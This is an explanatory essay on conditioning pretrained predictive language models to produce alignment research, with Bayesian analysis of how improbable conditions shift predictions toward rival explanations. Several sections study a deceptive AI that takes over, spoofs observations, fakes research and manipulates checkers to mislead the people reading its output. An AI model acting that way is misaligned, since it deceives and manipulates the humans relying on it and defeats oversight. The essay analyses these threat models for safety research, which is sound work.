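# The tradeoff between usefulness and plausibility when a predictive model is conditioned for safety

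## Predictors, conditions and the plan to get research from them

A language model is a program that takes the first part of a document and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text produces a whole passage. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which they adjust the model to predict the text of a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. They then adjust it again so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

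Starting in 2021, a small group of researchers asked what people could do with a far more powerful model trained only through the first stage. Such a model would be a predictor, which means it would predict observations from the observations it has, without pursuing any goal in the world. The researchers' plan was to give it the opening of a document that would be very useful if it existed, such as a report that solves an open problem in AI safety, and then read the continuation. The opening is the condition, meaning the text or other observation that the predictor takes as given. But such documents are rare for good reasons, and an accurate predictor's output will reflect those reasons.

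### How a prompt turns into a condition

To continue a text well, a model has to work out where the text came from. *Steerable by Design* (2026) has the simplest illustration. Suppose the training text comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and carries no labels. Write *s* for the source, *c* for the text so far and *w* for the next token. The best prediction is then an average over the two sources, weighted by how likely each one is:

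$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid c)\, P(w \mid s, c)$$

The first factor is the probability that the text comes from source *s*, given the text so far. The second is the probability of the next token if the text comes from *s*. If the two sources, Reddit and Wikipedia, are equally common and the opening sentence is nine times as frequent on Reddit, the first factor is 0.9 for Reddit and the continuation will mostly read like Reddit. Whoever writes the opening therefore controls the first factor, even without mentioning a website.

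Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, found that a network trained only to predict text inferred this kind of hidden variable, and that the inference affected what it wrote. He generated an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A accepts one set of propositions, type B accepts a different set, and type O accepts both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article had ten statements by one unnamed author. After training a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles, he fitted a linear classifier to its internal state at the fifth token. The classifier correctly identified the author type for 98% of new articles. When he started the network from the average internal state of type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

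GPT-3, a full-sized model, did something similar when it completed text about Pat, who is watching a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. When the text described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the text described Pat as new to the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat bet on the bowling ball and was wrong. The physics was right both times, but Pat's prediction changed to fit the description.

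The formula is an idealisation. The survey *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes the established view as one in which training supplies a prior and the prompt updates it, but it also mentions 2024 work that found language models violating a condition that true Bayesian prediction must satisfy. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the best-known proof covers an ideal predictor on mixtures of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unseen states, and does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Andreas also thought real models infer authors much less cleanly than his toy model did. The plan to get research out of a predictor relies heavily on the formula, but the objection to the plan depends only on the weaker claim that continuations shift toward whatever best explains the prompt, for which there is good evidence.

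It is also still how people inside the industry describe pre-trained models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain that one can make a rudimentary assistant by giving such a model a transcript of a person talking to a helpful assistant and letting it fill in the assistant's next line. An early version of the trick used fourteen sample conversations. The model goes on predicting, and the transcript conditions it so that helpful replies become the likely ones. (How far the description survives the second stage of training is an open question, which they acknowledge.)

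### The camera

Andreas wrote about inferring authors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the fullest statement of the plan, argues that to predict what people write, a strong model must also model their surroundings to some extent, because these influence the writing. Hubinger and colleagues expect the model to represent the writer's immediate environment in some detail and remote parts of the world only roughly.

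Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from an earlier report on "eliciting latent knowledge" by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A diamond sits in a vault, a camera watches it, and an AI predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the image stays the same, so the owner cannot learn from a predicted image whether the diamond is still there. For a language model, Hubinger and colleagues say, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. People put things on the internet, developers scrape and filter some of it, and software splits the result into tokens, which the model predicts.

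Users can only impose observation conditionals on such a model, which are conditions on what someone sees or writes rather than on what is true. For example, they can condition on a report appearing under the title "A solution to problem X", but not on the report being correct. Adding more evidence helps, but that evidence also consists of observations. Somebody could have faked or mislabelled even a web address attached to the text as metadata.

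The Wikipedia and Reddit formula also applies when *s* stands for a whole situation. Users have one situation in mind, the intended world, in which, for example, competent human researchers worked on the problem and wrote the report. Any other situation that would produce the same observation is a rival explanation, such as a short story, a hoax, a prompt that someone typed to test a model, or a deceptive AI passing off its own text as the researchers'. The prediction is a mixture of all these situations, including the intended world, each weighted by its probability given the condition. A user who samples a single continuation gets a draw from that mixture, with no label showing which situation it belongs to.

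Conditioning a predictor on a future event should also change what it infers about the present. If treasure is found in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there today. These inferences can be hard to foresee. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area would need another explanation, and might infer that there had been an earthquake. Because the same condition can have different implications for a better-informed predictor, users cannot tell from its wording what the predictor will infer.

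None of this requires the model to contain a literal causal network. Hubinger and colleagues posted a version to the Alignment Forum, where a reader objected that the account seemed far too strong. A coauthor replied that the causal network and the backward inference were only ways to think about how a predictor might work.

Nor does a condition have to be a prompt. Developers can also impose one by fine-tuning, that is, by further training. In one common method they assign each text *x* a reward *r*(*x*) and penalise the model for drifting away from its original distribution π, with a weight β on the penalty. If training reaches the optimum, the new distribution is

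$$\pi'(x) \propto \pi(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

which has the shape of Bayes' rule: a prior, π, multiplied by a term for the strength of the evidence. Give a huge reward to texts that open with a certain sentence and none to the rest, and the result is close to what a prompt with that sentence would have produced. Rewards can also express conditions that no fixed string of words can, such as "contains no violence". The price is that developers know which texts they rewarded and may have little idea what situation the reward points to. More cheerful text could come from happier authors, or from authors with a censor looking over their shoulders.

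### The plan and where it came from

The proposal is to choose conditions under which the text most likely comes from a group of human researchers doing excellent safety research, and then to read what the model predicts they would write. Safety research is the standard example, but Hubinger and colleagues think any equally hard task would raise the same difficulties. The plan requires human authors because a faithful prediction of a dangerous AI's output could itself be dangerous. This rules out an easy way to get better answers. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells a story about a user who got a dumb answer from a model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a smart one.

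Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, had already described models like GPT-3 as "multiverse generators", with collaborative writing in mind. The safety application developed in online posts during 2022, and credit for it is slightly unclear. Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) attributes the strategy to Janus, a writer known for the theory that language models are simulators, while Johannes Treutlein's *Training goals for large language models* (2022) attributes the main idea to McDonell and Reynolds. Hubinger mentored Jose, Treutlein and James Lucassen, whose post followed in September. Adam Jermyn wrote his post to answer a question from Hubinger. Jermyn and Treutlein then co-wrote the 2023 paper with Hubinger.

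Of these posts, Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) has the most ambitious scenario. Humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its output on the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend). This continues until the year 4000, when researchers publish a textbook with proofs. Over the following century, machine proof checkers and independent readers confirm it. The prompt ends where the textbook begins. Treutlein had a more modest plan in mind. Researchers would train the model further on alignment papers and forum posts, have it draft, criticise and summarise new ones, and then train it again on its output.

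Lucassen's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) gives the most concrete account of how to describe a desired world to the model. To condition on a world that cooperates on alignment, the prompter writes the press statements, news articles and research publications that such a world would have left on the internet, then ends the prompt with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". Lucassen describes prompting as asking the model how a text would continue if it had been in the training data.

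Jose argues that using a predictor is safer than building an agent, a system that picks its outputs for their effects, because a predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, while an optimizer ranks them by how well they score. If a predictor is asked for a world with a lot of paperclips, the most likely answer is that somebody buys a lot of paperclips at a shop. An optimizer given the same request might start turning everything within reach into paperclips.

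Treutlein's case has more to do with training. A forecast of a market crash can help to cause one, so scoring a system on its forecasts of the future gives it an incentive to make self-fulfilling ones. If developers only ever score a model on text that already exists, its predictions cannot change that text, at least not by any ordinary causal route. He also thought it easier to train a model to match a distribution of text than to pursue human values. Hubinger and colleagues add that prediction is a simple objective, which they expect training to instil more reliably than a complicated one. On these grounds they called conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of language models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to formalize one version of the hope for a harmless predictor.

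Treutlein conceded that a text predictor would generally be less useful than an AI that tries to help. He also saw that a model could match all existing text perfectly and still do something unexpected with a new kind of prompt, which is the only kind the plan uses. Jermyn ended with a similar worry that most of the exciting uses would be lost if the model stopped being a good model of the world under unusual conditions.

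### An example from GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of the plan on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model now several generations out of date. They ran it at temperature zero, so it always chose the most likely next token. The first prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began with a statement that, unfortunately, "there is no single solution", followed by general advice about defining goals and including ethical considerations. This is a good prediction, because a document with that title written in 2022 would very probably contain no such solution.

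They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a well-known group in the field. This time the model's continuation said that the report "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem" and would give a comprehensive set of principles and strategies.

Naming a research group thus made the model continue a document closer to the kind the plan needs. The example supports very little beyond that. It is one pair of prompts, although the authors say that each sample was their first attempt. The second text claims a solution but contains none, so only the tone improved. The authors also note that they had elicited an article claiming to solve alignment and could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it. Every observation conditional has this limit. The model had also been fine-tuned. When the authors tried some of the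 prompts on its purely pre-trained relative, the output at temperature zero was too repetitive to support much of a conclusion, though that model also seemed to treat the bare title as a claim the article would not fulfil. An earlier draft used a future date in place of the group's name, but the authors removed that example after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

A commenter on Treutlein's post argued that training data already contains text by people pretending to write from later decades, so he saw no reason for a model asked for a textbook from a century ahead to produce a real one rather than an imitation. He had searched for an essay written as if from the future and quickly found a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future". Treutlein agreed that prompting alone would probably not be enough for a model trained on human text. He suggested training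 models to condition on observations separately from the text, so that a date would count as more than an author's claim.

Lucassen noted a general difficulty in getting results much better than the real world is on track to produce. Users have to ask for unlikely scenarios, and if a scenario is too unlikely, the model's prediction may reflect some other explanation for it. A condition is worth imposing only if it specifies something better than people would have had anyway, and better results tend to be less probable in the intended world. As that probability falls, other explanations account for more of the prediction, so users who ask for more valuable work have less reason to think it comes from the researchers they had in mind.

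## Why an improbable condition changes which world the model predicts

Almost every text that people give a language model is extremely improbable. If the model gives each token of an ordinary 300-token diary entry a probability of one in eight, the whole entry has a probability of about one in 10<sup>271</sup>. The most likely continuation is still just more of the diary. This kind of improbability does no harm, because the text is about equally improbable under every explanation of it. A novelist inventing a diary would have been about as unlikely to write those exact words as a real person keeping one, so the words are hardly evidence for either.

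Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write *C* for the condition, *I* for the intended world and *R* for a rival explanation. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid C)}{P(R \mid C)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(C \mid I)}{P(C \mid R)}$$

The first fraction on the right gives the odds between the two explanations before conditioning. The second is the condition's plausibility, which is its probability in the intended world divided by its probability under the rival. For the diary entry, both probabilities are around 10<sup>-271</sup>, so the second fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

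Suppose the document is instead a news report, dated next month, that a research group has published a complete solution to the alignment problem. The improbability of the exact wording again cancels out, but the improbability of the event does not. Suppose that 99 in 100 documents of this kind are real news and one is fiction, and that one real report in 100,000 would announce such a solution, compared with one fictional report in 100. The condition multiplies the initial odds of 99 to 1 in favour of real news by one thousandth, which leaves fiction about ten times as likely as news. These figures are invented, but they show how a condition far more probable than the diary entry can change which world the model predicts.

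How quickly the intended world loses out depends on which other origins the text could have.

### The rival explanations

Fiction and parody are the easiest alternatives to picture. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious textbook. They suggest also conditioning on observations that the textbook is still online days later, that it did not go up on 1 April, that specialists elsewhere discuss its technical content, and that well-known researchers have cryptographically signed statements that it is correct. Jokes seldom meet all these conditions, so each one makes a joke less likely, and Hubinger and colleagues do not expect fiction to be a severe problem in the long run.

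Honest error can also explain many of the same observations. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines a prompt in which someone called Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and then does well on a benchmark of research tasks. She might be what she claims, an overconfident human who got lucky, or a deceptive AI that is playing along until it can take control. Adding 132 mathematical proofs by Alice to the prompt makes the lucky human much less likely, but it does little to rule out the deceptive AI, which can presumably prove theorems too.

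Jermyn then tries a stronger version, in which Alice has solved 47 open problems and three machine proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. He notes that an Alice who had taken over the world could have manipulated the checkers and the researchers. He suggests asking her for some of the proofs and checking them outside the prediction, which would test her mathematics but not reveal her motives.

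Someone may also have written a sufficiently odd text as a prompt for a model. If that is the most likely origin, an accurate continuation might be more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can reliably disguise prompts as genuine documents, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is far too hard to factor with known methods. A genuine document from the far future might contain its two prime factors, and a predictor could verify them by multiplication, but a person forging such a document today could not supply them.

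Their alternative is to hope that training produces a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would appear in the world if the prompt were real. They think this is plausible but are unsure. Even a model like that could go wrong if its training data contained collections of prompts, since the most plausible place for a strange text might be one of those collections. But companies have a commercial reason to solve this problem, because a model that only extends prompts is of no use to customers.

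A similar problem arises when the best explanation for the text is that the model wrote it. Sampling adds each generated token to the condition, so during a long answer the condition soon consists mostly of the model's own writing. If the model can recognise that writing, almost any continuation becomes an accurate prediction, because whatever it predicts becomes the text. Nothing outside the model then constrains what it writes. Whether this happens depends on whether the model is better at recognising its own text than at imitating other people's, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that recognition is usually easier.

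In one early example, they had text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, write an article called "The future of AI" and then complete a line naming the author. It named "an AI writer". When they put the author line before the article instead, the model named someone called Sophia. The article itself may have become evidence that a machine wrote it. But author lines at the end of an article may also be more common in machine-written text, and developers had fine-tuned this model in ways that might have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

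A condition that contradicts the known world can lead the model to predict a simulated one. For example, a video with subtle violations of physics probably comes from an animated film, so the model should predict more of the film. A more serious problem arises if the model gives some probability to all its training data having come from a simulation, perhaps one run by a future AI to influence its predictions. A convenient coincidence, such as a random number generator producing the number users needed, is evidence for this, because whoever runs a simulation can arrange coincidences. Hubinger and colleagues see no condition that would rule it out, since anything users could specify could also happen inside a simulation. They would prefer a model that considers only the physical process by which people collected its data, and they think users would need to look inside the model to be confident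 they had one.

An unlikely condition can also change how the predicted people behave. Suppose a company makes decisions by having a model predict an interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that the questions make sense only if somebody is using his answers to run a company, and conclude that he is in a simulation. He might then start answering differently from the real Gates, even though the model is still predicting the intended person.

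Among the rival explanations for an improbable condition, Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a deceptive AI. Suppose users condition on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing within a year. The model may assign a higher probability to a hidden AI having written a false solution to manipulate whoever reads the prediction than to human researchers having finished so quickly. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the training data need not contain any such AI, and that the model need not be superhuman. The model only has to represent the possibility that such a system exists and what it might write. They compare the model to a human researcher trying to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, whose advice nobody should follow even though the researcher has only human abilities.

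A commenter on Jermyn's post described a scenario in which a deceptive AI took over a couple of years ago and has since put the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people elsewhere would predict it and copy its work. The commenter reasoned that users assume their own present is safe. But if a future is very unlikely given that present, more of its probability will tend to come from other pasts, and some of those contain hidden AIs.

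The commenter also appealed to an older argument about the universal prior, an idealised starting point for prediction that gives some weight to every computer program that could have generated the data, and more to shorter ones. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* summarises the argument as saying that optimal prediction amounts to Bayesian inference from this prior, which is "probably malign". The concern is that some of the short programs describe worlds whose inhabitants would try to steer the predictions.

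A commenter on Jermyn's post objected that a language model's prior comes from an enormous amount of text about the world, so there is no reason to expect it to favour short descriptions, and asked why a hidden AI should be a likelier explanation than "humans happened to do this weird thing". The answer does not require the universal prior. People often do odd things, but of countless different kinds, so the particular oddity that a user specified gets only a small share of the total probability of human oddities. An AI that wanted users to read its text would aim for exactly that oddity. A hidden AI can therefore explain the observation better even if it was initially much less likely than human eccentricity.

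Adding more observations helps rule out a joke, but it doesn't help in the same way against such an AI. An AI able to fake the textbook could also fake the news coverage and the signed endorsements. Each added observation makes the condition less probable in the intended world but, if the AI is competent enough, hardly any less probable in the AI's world. Observations added to exclude parody can therefore make deception a more probable explanation.

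### Accurate predictions of the wrong world

In all these cases except the simulation of Gates, users get an accurate prediction of a world they did not have in mind. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* illustrates this with a time-travel device from a Harry Potter fan novel. A man plans to receive a sheet of paper from his future self and, unless it has the right password to some system, to change what it says before sending it back. A history in which the paper has a wrong password would contradict itself, so he expects to read the right one. But the sheet may say only "Do not mess with time", because a history in which that message frightens him into copying it out is also consistent, and simpler. The selection works properly in that case, but the man has failed to exclude an easier way of meeting his condition.

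A failure to generalise is a different problem, in which the model is given a condition unlike anything in its training and produces text that would not follow from any coherent world, intended or otherwise. A commenter on Jose's post thought it too hasty to picture a simulated human behind the output when the prompt describes something as unfamiliar as a superhuman alignment researcher, because human thinking might no longer be a useful guide to what generates the text. The commenter proposed asking whether prompts that look equally reasonable in advance produce similar or radically different advice. Jose replied that, in his limited experience with GPT-3, larger models seemed to depend less on phrasing. That is only an impression, and experiments are needed to find out how far real models generalise.

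The two problems respond differently to progress. A more capable model should generalise better, but it should also be better at working out where a text came from, so it will find more of the flaws in a set of invented documents. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists as an open question whether a superhuman model would see the documents as obvious fakes even if people put "tons of work" into them. The calculation that follows assumes a model that generalises perfectly, so it describes a problem that would remain after engineers had removed the ordinary errors.

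### How quickly the intended world loses ground

Lucassen worked out the effect of a hidden AI under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The AI knows that people run predictions of this kind and wants to influence the world where they run them. It can foresee what they will condition on and arrange events to match. Anyone who reads its output loses immediately. Lucassen also assumes that the users' own world contains no such AI, since they would already have lost if it did.

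Lucassen suggests several possible reasons why an AI that had already taken over its world might stage fake alignment research. The AI may think that it could be in a simulation, even if everything around it looks real. It may treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere choose, and so act as it would like all of them to act. Or it may reason as in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent accepts a loss on one outcome of a coin toss because a reliable predictor would have rewarded the same disposition on the other. In Lucassen's sketch, the AI controls whole galaxies, so it could easily spend a thousand years on the fake research.

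The derivation takes only a few steps. Let *n* be the probability, before anyone imposes a condition, that the predicted world contains no deceptive AI. Let *c* be the probability of the condition in a world without one. Let *s* be the spoofing probability, which is the chance that a deceptive AI, if it existed, would produce exactly the observation that users condition on. The condition can come true without an AI, with probability *nc*, or because of an AI, with probability (1 − *n*)*s*. The chance that the model is predicting a world without a deceptive AI is the first of these divided by their sum:

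$$P(\text{no deceptive AI} \mid C) = \frac{nc}{nc + (1-n)s}$$

Lucassen sets *s* to 1 throughout. Suppose *n* is 0.99, meaning the model initially assigns a 99% probability to there being no deceptive AI. The table shows the probability of the intended world for three values of *c*, first under Lucassen's assumption and then with a spoofing probability of 0.01.

| Probability of the condition without a deceptive AI (*c*) | Chance of the intended world if *s* = 1 | Chance of the intended world if *s* = 0.01 |
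|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 91% |

The model starts at odds of 99 to 1 against a deceptive AI, and the condition multiplies those odds by *c*/*s*. If *s* is 1, a *c* of one in ten lowers the odds to about 10 to 1, one in a hundred makes them roughly even, and one in a thousand makes them about 10 to 1 in favour of the AI. Each tenfold cut in *c* divides the odds by ten, whatever they were at the start. A higher *n* only means that *c* must be smaller before the AI becomes the likelier explanation.

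These percentages somewhat overstate the probability of the intended world, because the formula counts every world without a deceptive AI as the one users wanted. Hoaxes, stories, prompts and honest mistakes would each add a term to the denominator. Lucassen does not estimate *n* either, but plots results for values from 0.01 to 0.99.

The length of the predicted period also affects the result, because an AI that does not exist at the start may appear before the end. According to Lucassen, predicting ten years of history might be fine, but somebody would probably build a misaligned AI during a thousand years with only weak conditions. However, people are less likely to solve a hard problem in a shorter period. Suppose a solution has one chance in 10,000 of appearing within a year and one in 100 within ten years, while *n* is 0.99 for the one-year period and 0.8 for the ten-year period. With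 *s* at 1, the chance of the intended world is about 1% for the one-year condition and 4% for the ten-year one, so the longer period is better in this example, though both chances are too low to be reassuring.

### When a prediction is worth the risk

The formula can also be read as a success rate. Suppose the condition is that some research plan succeeds. Lucassen assumes that a prediction of the intended world would then contain a usable solution, so the chance of success by prediction is *nc*/(*nc* + 1 − *n*). The chance of success by carrying out the plan in reality is just *c*. Comparing the two, prediction does better whenever

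$$c < 2 - \frac{1}{n}$$

At *n* = 0.99, predicting is better than executing for every plan with less than about a 99% chance of working. At *n* = 0.6, this is true only of plans with less than one chance in three, and at *n* = 0.5 it is true of none. A plan that would succeed once in a thousand attempts has a 9% chance through prediction at *n* = 0.99, because the condition lets users skip the failures and read the outcome of a success. In 2022, Lucassen thought that *n* was probably high and the available plans poor, so people should predict instead of executing.

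The comparison treats all failures as equally bad, which seems too generous to prediction. A research plan that fails in reality may leave time to try another. On Lucassen's own assumptions, a manipulated prediction would not. His lower limit on *c* deals with part of this by bringing in whatever else the users could do. It tells them never to impose a condition whose probability is below

$$\text{odds of a deceptive AI} \times \text{odds of success by other means}$$

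A condition with probability *c* multiplies the odds of a safe prediction, *n*/(1 − *n*), by *c*. If the resulting odds are lower than the odds of success with the users' best alternative, they should choose the alternative. For example, if *n* is 0.99, the odds of a safe prediction are 99 to 1 before conditioning. If the alternative has an 80% chance of success, its odds are 4 to 1, so the condition's probability must be at least 4/99, or about 4%. A condition with a probability of 2% would give a safe prediction only 66% of the time, which is worse than the alternative. If the alternative had just a 10% chance of success, the minimum would drop to about 0.1%. Users with poor alternatives can therefore justify much less probable conditions.

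Lucassen does not recommend going near the limit. Even if every safe prediction leads to success, a condition exactly at the limit is only as good as the alternative, and using one would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. He adds that the alternative may be to stop and let events run their course. Each useful prediction improves the odds that stopping will turn out well, which raises the limit for the next prediction, so users should eventually stop.

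Hubinger and colleagues reach a closely related limit by considering conditions meant to make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. Such a condition can reduce the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system later in the predicted world, but not the chance that one already exists, because a system able to spoof any observation could have spoofed the disaster too. If users choose a condition that the model considers less probable than an existing malign superintelligence, they should therefore expect output from the superintelligence.

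The two explanations are equally likely when *nc* = (1 − *n*)*s*, so the floor on *c* is *s*(1 − *n*)/*n*. With *s* at 1 and *n* at 0.99, the floor is about 1%, which is also what Lucassen's rule gives for users whose alternative has an even chance of success. Below the floor, the wrong world is more likely than the right one, but the risk rises steadily as *c* falls and is already 9% when *c* is 0.1. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the possibility that all the data come from a simulation sets a second floor in the same way. They expect that users can lower the first floor by predicting from a date when nobody could have built such an AI, but they see no similar way to lower the second.

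### How firm the floor is

The assumption that *s* is close to 1 cannot hold for every possible text. The diary entry has a probability of one in 10<sup>271</sup> without an AI, so if an AI were certain to produce it, an AI would be by far the most likely explanation. But no AI could be certain to produce it, because it would have to guess 300 tokens that somebody chose for no particular reason. At most, it could foresee the general content of a condition, such as a solution to the alignment problem. The exact wording would then be about as improbable with an AI as without one, so its probability would cancel out of the formula. For the formula to give sensible answers, both *c* and *s* have to refer to the general content.

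In a comment on Lucassen's post, Jermyn asked what happens if the AI must also guess the content. If it guesses right with probability *p*, the update in its favour is *p* to *c* instead of 1 to *c*, and when *p* is smaller than *c* the condition counts against the AI. Users could try to make *p* that small by preparing ten strategies and picking one at random, which would hold *p* to 0.1 or less. Guessing might also be hard because a thousand different weather patterns could each push politics in a helpful direction.

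In Lucassen's example, a helpful event with a probability of 1/4 produces a fourfold update towards a deceptive AI. Conditioning on one of four such events, chosen at random, removes the update, because the AI guesses right a quarter of the time, which matches the event's ordinary probability. But the four events have to be mutually exclusive, since otherwise the AI could bring about all of them without guessing. Four mutually exclusive events with a probability of 1/4 each cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway and the users gain nothing from the prediction.

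If each event has a probability of 1/8 instead, the random choice gives a twofold update. But users would get the same update by conditioning on the statement that one of the four events happens, which has a probability of 1/2. In general, choosing at random among *k* mutually exclusive events of probability *c* has the same effect as a single condition of probability *kc*. Jermyn agreed and concluded that users should impose the least specific condition that achieves their goal. The post gives similar advice. Details help people estimate whether a plan would work, but each detail written into the condition makes it less probable. Lucassen still wanted a rigorous proof before giving up on random choice, because more complicated cases might offer some benefit with no downside.

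This exchange deals only with unpredictability that the users create, which lowers *s* but also loses some of the selection they wanted. A low *s* is more valuable when it comes from the AI's motives or abilities. Hubinger and colleagues grant that many malign superintelligences might have no interest in deceiving people who use predictors. If only one in a hundred would try, and the others would produce the condition no more often than humans do, *s* is about 0.01 and the floor falls by a factor of almost a hundred. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their argument still holds if spoofing is less likely, but with a lower floor. They are right, but a change of that size could decide whether a particular request is reasonable.

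Limits on the AI's abilities are harder to rely on. Hubinger and colleagues discuss conditioning on the output of a truly random number generator, which even a superintelligence could not control. But users can only condition on the reported number, and the model may find it more likely that an AI hacked the device or tricked people into thinking they were using a genuine random number generator. An AI would probably also have little difficulty foreseeing the broad request, since people have discussed the plan on public forums.

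All three quantities are also the model's own estimates, so if users think a condition is fairly likely and the model does not, the model's estimate determines what it predicts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, users might condition on a nuclear war that sets back chip production but leaves some safety researchers alive to work undisturbed, believing that such a war is not very improbable. A model with a better grasp of international politics might consider the war extremely improbable, and could then find it more likely that a deceptive AI is faking it. The model's estimate is also the one that matters for *n*. Hubinger and colleagues note that mere uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could lead a model to assign a high probability to a powerful AI already existing.

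More knowledge could help. If there is no deceptive AI, a well-informed model should have evidence of that, and Lucassen observes that *n* may then differ a good deal from the users' estimate. But he also points out that a model whose only evidence comes from the internet cannot easily rule out an AI that keeps its traces off the internet.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities before conditioning on anything, at least for future events. They expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present. But the model's probability for an event includes every way the event could come about, so it equals *nc* + (1 − *n*)*s*, the whole denominator of the formula. With *n* at 0.99, *c* at 0.001 and *s* at 1, that probability is about 1.1%. Users who knew that the floor was about 1% might think the condition just acceptable, although human researchers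 account for only a tenth of a percentage point of the 1.1%. To learn *c*, users would need the model's probability for the event in a world without a deceptive AI, and they cannot condition directly on the absence of one.

A model conditioned on astonishingly good alignment research in the present might infer that other, unmentioned parts of the world are different too, for instance that the whole field is further along than it really is. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that this could limit how improbable the scenario is under the model, and so how strange its predictions get.

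How much this helps depends on why the model does it. If it is ordinary inference about the world, *c* already includes the chance that the field is further along, multiplied by the chance of a solution in that case. If the model gives these probabilities of one in 100 and one in 10, *c* is at least 0.001. Users who had thought only of a sudden breakthrough may have underestimated *c*, but the floor is unchanged, and this condition is still below it when *n* is 0.99 and *s* is 1.

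Alternatively, the model may have learned to treat a strange prompt as a request to imagine a suitable world and fill in the background charitably. The formula would not apply to such a model, because it would not weigh the explanations by their probability. Asking it about unlikely events might be much safer. But pre-training rewards accurate prediction of existing text, which gives no obvious reason for this habit to develop, so users would need separate evidence that their model had it.

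## What makes an output useful and how much selection it takes

Setting a minimum probability for conditions would hardly matter if people could get everything they wanted from probable ones. Whether they can depends on what they would have had without the model, because an output is useful to the extent that it improves on that. A predicted literature survey saves a week if a team would have finished one of the same quality next week, while a predicted solution to a problem that nobody was going to solve for twenty years saves twenty years.

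Rarity alone doesn't make an output useful, as the 300-token diary entry shows. But an accurate predictor mostly writes what researchers would ordinarily write, which is roughly what people would have gotten without it. Users who want better work therefore have to condition on the research having gone unusually well.

Volume is a partial exception, because ordinary reports can be useful in large numbers. A model could write a thousand of them in an afternoon, and the condition "a competent researcher wrote this" is not at all improbable. But the ambitious form of the plan needs reports that are better than ordinary, and users have to select for those.

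### What people could do and what they are likely to do

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish requests by who could meet them. A median person could do some of the requested work, so an ordinary human author is a plausible source for it. Other work is beyond most people but within the "max human" level, which covers anything that some group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Work above that level is beyond any conceivable human society. They argue that asking for it essentially guarantees that the model will predict an AI, because human authors would have practically no chance of producing it.

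The max human level describes what people could do, however unlikely they are to do it. Suppose the fifty best mathematicians alive could prove some theorem if they had five uninterrupted years and unlimited funds. The proof is below the max human level even if nobody intends to give them the time or the money. But the proof may be far too unlikely to appear for a condition that requires it to be usable.

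The plausibility of a request also changes over time. Hubinger and colleagues compare conditioning on "an exceptionally strong chess game" in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990, the most likely players were two exceptional humans. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a chess program, because strong chess programs had become much more common, even though people had not become worse at chess. Similarly, as AI systems get better at research, conditioning on excellent research could make an AI author increasingly likely, even if human researchers remain just as likely to produce such work.

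### Asking for no more than the model can do

The model's own ability also limits how much selection is useful. Suppose the best work a model can produce matches that of one research group in 50. Conditioning on work of that standard already gets the model's best output. Conditioning on work that only one group in 5,000 could match gets no better text, but humans are a hundred times less likely to meet that condition. If the odds against a deceptive AI able to spoof either condition start at 10,000 to 1, they fall to 200 to 1 with the first condition and to 2 to 1 with the second.

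Hubinger and colleagues argue that users should stay on what they call the capability elicitation frontier, which means asking a model at each stage of its development for the most it can do and no more. They therefore think it is a bad idea to ask for "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" before a model can write one. They expect the frontier to pass through three regions as models improve. At first, any request is safe because the model has no dangerous abilities to elicit. Then careful conditioning may be enough to keep requests safe. Eventually the model's abilities exceed the maximum human level, and Hubinger and colleagues know of no safe way to elicit them.

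Their method for finding the frontier is to list conditions in order of decreasing probability, measure how output quality changes down the list, and stop when the quality stops improving.

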